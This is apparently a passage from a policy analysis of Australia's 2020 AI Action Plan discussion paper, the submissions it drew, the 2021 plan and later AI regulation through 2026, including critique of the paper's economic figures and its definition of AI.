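GPAI left each member to set its own domestic AI policy. Australia began on 29 October 2020, when the department published *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* and asked for views on it. Sadler reported in *Govt seeks input on looming AI action plan* that the paper was 27 pages long and that submissions would close on 27 November.

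The department's draft vision was that Australia would develop and use AI responsibly to solve national problems, build competitive businesses and increase collective wellbeing. The department listed 18 potential actions in four streams, followed by 14 questions.

| Stream | Potential actions |
|---|---|
| Business | Increase adoption; help businesses and government develop, pilot and assess AI; ensure access to trusted and ethical AI; get Australian AI companies into foreign markets faster; improve data sharing and the value of Australian data |
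| Research | Focus on national priorities; expand data and digital infrastructure; improve collaboration and the spread of knowledge; commercialise more research |
| People | Train more AI researchers and engineers, from more diverse backgrounds; teach basic AI skills; support lifelong learning; improve leaders' understanding of AI |
| Society | Raise public awareness; keep regulation up to date; promote Australian values and responsible AI abroad; encourage safe, Australian-made AI; foster a global market of trusted suppliers |

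The paper carried a disclaimer that it "does not indicate commitment by the Australian Government to a particular course of action". The department wrote only that actions "could focus on" these aims, and gave them no budgets, deadlines or responsible agencies. It also asked readers open questions, such as whether Australia had the right vision for AI and which security issues it should consider.

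### What the main actions would have meant

Better data sharing had the clearest practical use. When Volvo tested a self-driving car in Australia, kangaroos' hopping confused its system for detecting large animals. A shared collection of footage from Australian roads would let any carmaker train a system to handle kangaroos. Medical records would be harder to share because of patients' privacy.

The department admitted that Australia could not match other countries' investment in AI. Without new money, focusing research on national priorities such as health or mining would have meant fewer grants for other AI research.

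The department saw migration as a way to fill short-term skills gaps while schools and universities trained more Australians. Keeping regulation up to date could have meant anything from publishing a guide to the Privacy Act to passing a new law. A market of trusted suppliers could have meant rules on whose AI systems government agencies were allowed to buy.

### Where the economic figures came from

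The largest figure the department gave was for digital innovation, including AI, which it said could be worth up to A$315 billion to Australia by 2028. The foreword omits "up to" and describes the sum as a prediction.

The paper's footnote cites *The Automation Advantage*, by the consultancy AlphaBeta, but the figure comes from the title of a different AlphaBeta report, *Digital Innovation* (2018), which Data61 commissioned. According to CIO's *Australia's $315BN digital opportunity is slipping away*, the figure measures gross economic value over a decade, from productivity gains in existing businesses as well as from new digital industries. CSIRO (2019) described it in similar terms. That averages A$31.5 billion a year from digital innovation of every kind. Neither description gives a separate figure for AI, so the estimate does not show how much AI would contribute.

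The department also wrote that 14 advanced economies had announced over A$86 billion in AI programs, a total it took from Data61's 2019 technology roadmap. The figure shows that other governments were treating AI as a priority, but it is a poor guide to annual spending because it counts announcements, which can cover many years.

The same roadmap supplied the estimate that Australian industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 AI professionals by 2030. This is the total workforce required in fields such as computer vision, robotics and data science, not the number of vacancies. The high estimate is about five times the low one, so the range is hard to use for planning university places or visas.

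Modelling by the analytics company Faethm and the Australian Computer Society suggested that the economy could gain 5.3 million jobs over 15 years, 1.2 million of them in technology. It also suggested that automation could displace 2.7 million workers, or 21 per cent of the workforce, a forecast the department put in a footnote. In the main text, the department wrote only that AI would displace some jobs, and it expected the narrow AI of the time to take over tasks more often than entire jobs.

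### How the department saw the risks

The department worried most about bias. It warned that data reflects the prejudices of the society that produced it, and proposed a more diverse AI workforce and closer attention to training data. A diverse team may notice problems that others miss, but someone still has to test how a system treats different groups.

The department also reported public unease about automated decisions that a system's owner could not explain, especially where safety was at stake, as in self-driving cars. It described one safeguard, a "golden rule" in border control. The Department of Home Affairs used AI to flag risky visa applications, but a person made any decision to refuse one. The rule helps, but the software still influences which applications get extra scrutiny. If it flags one nationality too often, officers may refuse more of those applicants even if they fairly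 judge every file they see.

The department wanted Australians to buy from suppliers that developed AI transparently and responsibly, and warned that some systems could threaten the country's sovereignty. It reported that stakeholders wanted some home-grown capability, mostly in defence and national security. The department also wanted Australian regulation to align with that of the countries likely to supply its AI, which would make trade easier but limit how far Australia could set its own rules.

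The department was much less concerned about general AI, meaning AI that can do everything a person can. It wrote that such AI was still "a very long way" off and might not be possible. It also wrote that existing systems could only be used for the task they were trained for, so that a model that recognises cancers in images, for example, could not recognise speech.

That was true of the cancer model, but it was already out of date as a general claim about AI. OpenAI had published GPT-3 five months earlier, in May 2020. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a text, but given a few examples in a prompt, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without further training. It made many mistakes, so the department had reason to doubt that human-level AI was close. Later general-purpose models can also write code and interpret images.

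The mistake matters for regulation. If every AI system had one job, a health regulator could check a diagnostic tool and a transport regulator could check a self-driving car. But a general-purpose model can be used in both fields and many others, and its developer may be the only one able to fix a flaw in it. The department's four streams included no action aimed at the developers of such models.

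### Existing law and voluntary principles

The department relied on laws that already applied to AI, such as the Privacy Act and the rules requiring government decisions to be lawful, fair and rational. The voluntary AI Ethics Principles covered some of what those laws did not. The paper's comparison shows that some other governments were going further.

| Government | Measure | Binding in October 2020? |
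|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Ethics Principles, November 2019 | No |
| Canada | Directive on automated decision-making, April 2019 | Yes, for federal departments |
| European Union | White paper on AI, February 2020 | No, but it proposed binding rules for high-risk AI |
| Singapore | Model governance framework, January 2019 | No |
| United States | Draft memorandum on new AI regulation, January 2020 | No |

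Canada's directive, in force since April 2020, was the most relevant to Australia. It regulated only the government's own use of automated decisions, so Australia could have copied it without settling the harder question of how to regulate business. Existing law did apply to Australian agencies, but robodebt had shown that stopping an unlawful system could take years.

The European proposal was broader. Developers of high-risk AI would have to let others test, inspect and certify their algorithms and data, with monitoring afterwards where needed. In 2020 this was still a policy paper, so Australia could reasonably wait for the final rules, but it had less reason to delay reviewing its own laws.

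### Who wanted binding rules?

The department received nearly 90 public submissions, according to the 2021 Action Plan. Some respondents complained about the four-week deadline, which the Allens Hub, a technology law centre at UNSW Sydney, called "extremely short". Ai Group dated its submission 1 December, four days late.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, made the strongest case for legal change. It wanted a more ambitious plan and a framework ranging from self-regulation to legislation for specific risks. It suggested that a central agency might coordinate the work.

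In its submission, the Allens Hub (2020) argued that law reform was too large a subject to be one item in the society stream and needed its own stream, run with bodies such as the Australian Law Reform Commission. It said it was naive to think that ethical principles alone could secure important social outcomes. For example, it argued that it should be illegal, as well as irresponsible, for an automated system to show certain job advertisements only to men. The centre wanted to update existing laws on discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and liability so that they worked whatever the technology, rather than introduce a law aimed at AI as such.

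The Allens Hub used an example from insurance to show why existing law might not be enough. Suppose an insurer deletes customers' sex from its records and uses a model to set prices. Engine size predicts claims, partly because men and women tend to drive different cars, so the model bases prices on it. One sex then pays more, although the model has no data on anyone's sex. A customer cannot detect this without knowing the model's inputs and other people's prices. The insurer may not detect it either, because it has deleted the data needed to test for it. The Allens Hub therefore wanted discrimination law to encourage companies to measure such effects.

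The Disability Innovation Institute at UNSW and the Australian Society for Computers and Law, a charity, co-signed the law centre's submission.

BSA (2020), which represents software companies including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, took a middle position. It wanted agencies to review existing laws first, to keep consumer protections working and to find rules that needlessly hindered AI. It argued that any new regulation should cover only high-risk uses and place each duty on the company best able to prevent the harm.

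BSA also wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining, in which software copies large amounts of material to extract information from it. Without one, developers could not be sure that training a model on copyrighted work was legal in Australia. Creative workers had the opposite interest. In December 2025 the ACTU, the country's main union federation, complained in *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* that multinational technology companies had taken these workers' work without paying for it.

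Ai Group was the most wary of regulation. It argued that regulation could "make or break" a young industry and drive investment to other countries. It cited a 2018 law on access to encrypted communications, saying that Parliament had rushed the law through and that it had damaged foreign trust in Australian products. Ai Group preferred standards and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, in private if it is worried about its intellectual property. Ai Group accepted new regulation only where the community would clearly gain overall.

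The fear of losing investment was reasonable, but businesses had also told the department during its consultations that they wanted clearer "guide rails" before they invested more in AI. A clear rule can cost a company less than years of uncertainty about what the law requires. BSA said the public's willingness to use AI would also depend on trust.

The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA 2020) objected mainly that three regulators set overlapping rules on data and information security for the same financial companies, which had to report similar information more than once. It wanted a single standard and a single regulator that was "accommodative to business". Removing duplicate reports would save money without weakening protection, but a regulator chosen for being accommodating might well weaken it.

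Industry groups also disagreed about the use of government data. BSA supported a bill to open more of it to accredited researchers. AFMA opposed treating the data as "there for the using", because companies and individuals had supplied it for other purposes.

Respondents also disputed the definition of AI. The department had adopted Data61's description of AI as technologies that solve problems and perform tasks autonomously. AFMA objected that this could include software that only follows fixed instructions, and preferred to limit AI to systems that adapt. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, so it would fall outside AFMA's definition and any AI law that used that definition. The Allens Hub criticised the department for counting sensors as AI, and warned that organisations would claim the AI label to win grants and avoid it to escape regulation.

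Extreme risks got little attention. Ai Group mentioned "existential threats" as one subject a national forum on AI might discuss. The charity Good Ancestors wrote about such risks at greater length in *Safe and responsible AI*, its submission to the government's 2023 consultation on that subject. It feared that the government was disregarding catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit" and called for an Australian laboratory to assess AI and build safe systems.

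### What survived in the 2021 Action Plan

The final plan came out in June 2021 with a more ambitious vision. Australia would now be "a global leader in developing and adopting trusted, secure and responsible AI". The 2021 Action Plan kept the four streams as focus areas and attached programs to them:

- For business, the government would set up a National AI Centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres, and fund AI projects in regional areas.
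- For skills, it would train a new group of AI graduates.
- For research, it would support AI projects that addressed national challenges.
- For responsible AI, it would continue to implement the AI Ethics Principles and promote Australia's values in international forums.

The A$124.1 million in the May 2021 Budget was about four times the 2018 package. Christian Porter, who had replaced Andrews as minister, wrote in the plan's foreword that direct investment in AI since 2018 came to almost half a billion dollars. The 2018 package, the Adelaide centre and the new money add up to only A$174 million. Most of the rest presumably came from research grants, medical research and defence projects, which the plan also lists as direct AI measures.

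The government funded much of what businesses and researchers had asked for, but adopted far less of what lawyers wanted. The plan's overview includes the review of the Privacy Act, which was already under way, but no separate program of law reform, central agency for AI regulation or binding rules specific to AI. It also leaves out the copyright exception BSA had asked for.

The plan repeated the A$315 billion estimate, this time writing "up to" A$315 billion and citing the correct AlphaBeta report. Its opening vision repeated the forecast of 1.2 million new technology jobs but did not mention the 2.7 million workers whom automation might displace. The plan kept Data61's description of AI but dropped sensors from the definition, along with the remark that general AI might be impossible. It carried the same disclaimer as the discussion paper, so its legal status was no stronger, although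 it now had funding.

### Regulation from 2021 to 2026

The most serious attempt at binding rules came in September 2024, under a Labor government. The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it had dismissed as a remote prospect in 2020. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep people in control and let those affected challenge decisions. The government could have added the guardrails to existing laws, passed a framework law to guide changes to those laws, or created a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) supported a new Act.

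The National AI Plan of December 2025 set the guardrails aside and relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise on risks. Ed Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner, welcomed the plan's recognition that privacy, consumer, copyright and workplace laws needed work. But he said in the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025) that the failure to modernise them was already "causing real harm" through scams, deepfakes and abuse. An expert quoted in the University of Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan released* (2025) objected that the plan funded some work on risk without making it a priority. The August 2026 announcements covered national AI standards and a parliamentary committee that can recommend legislation but cannot pass it.
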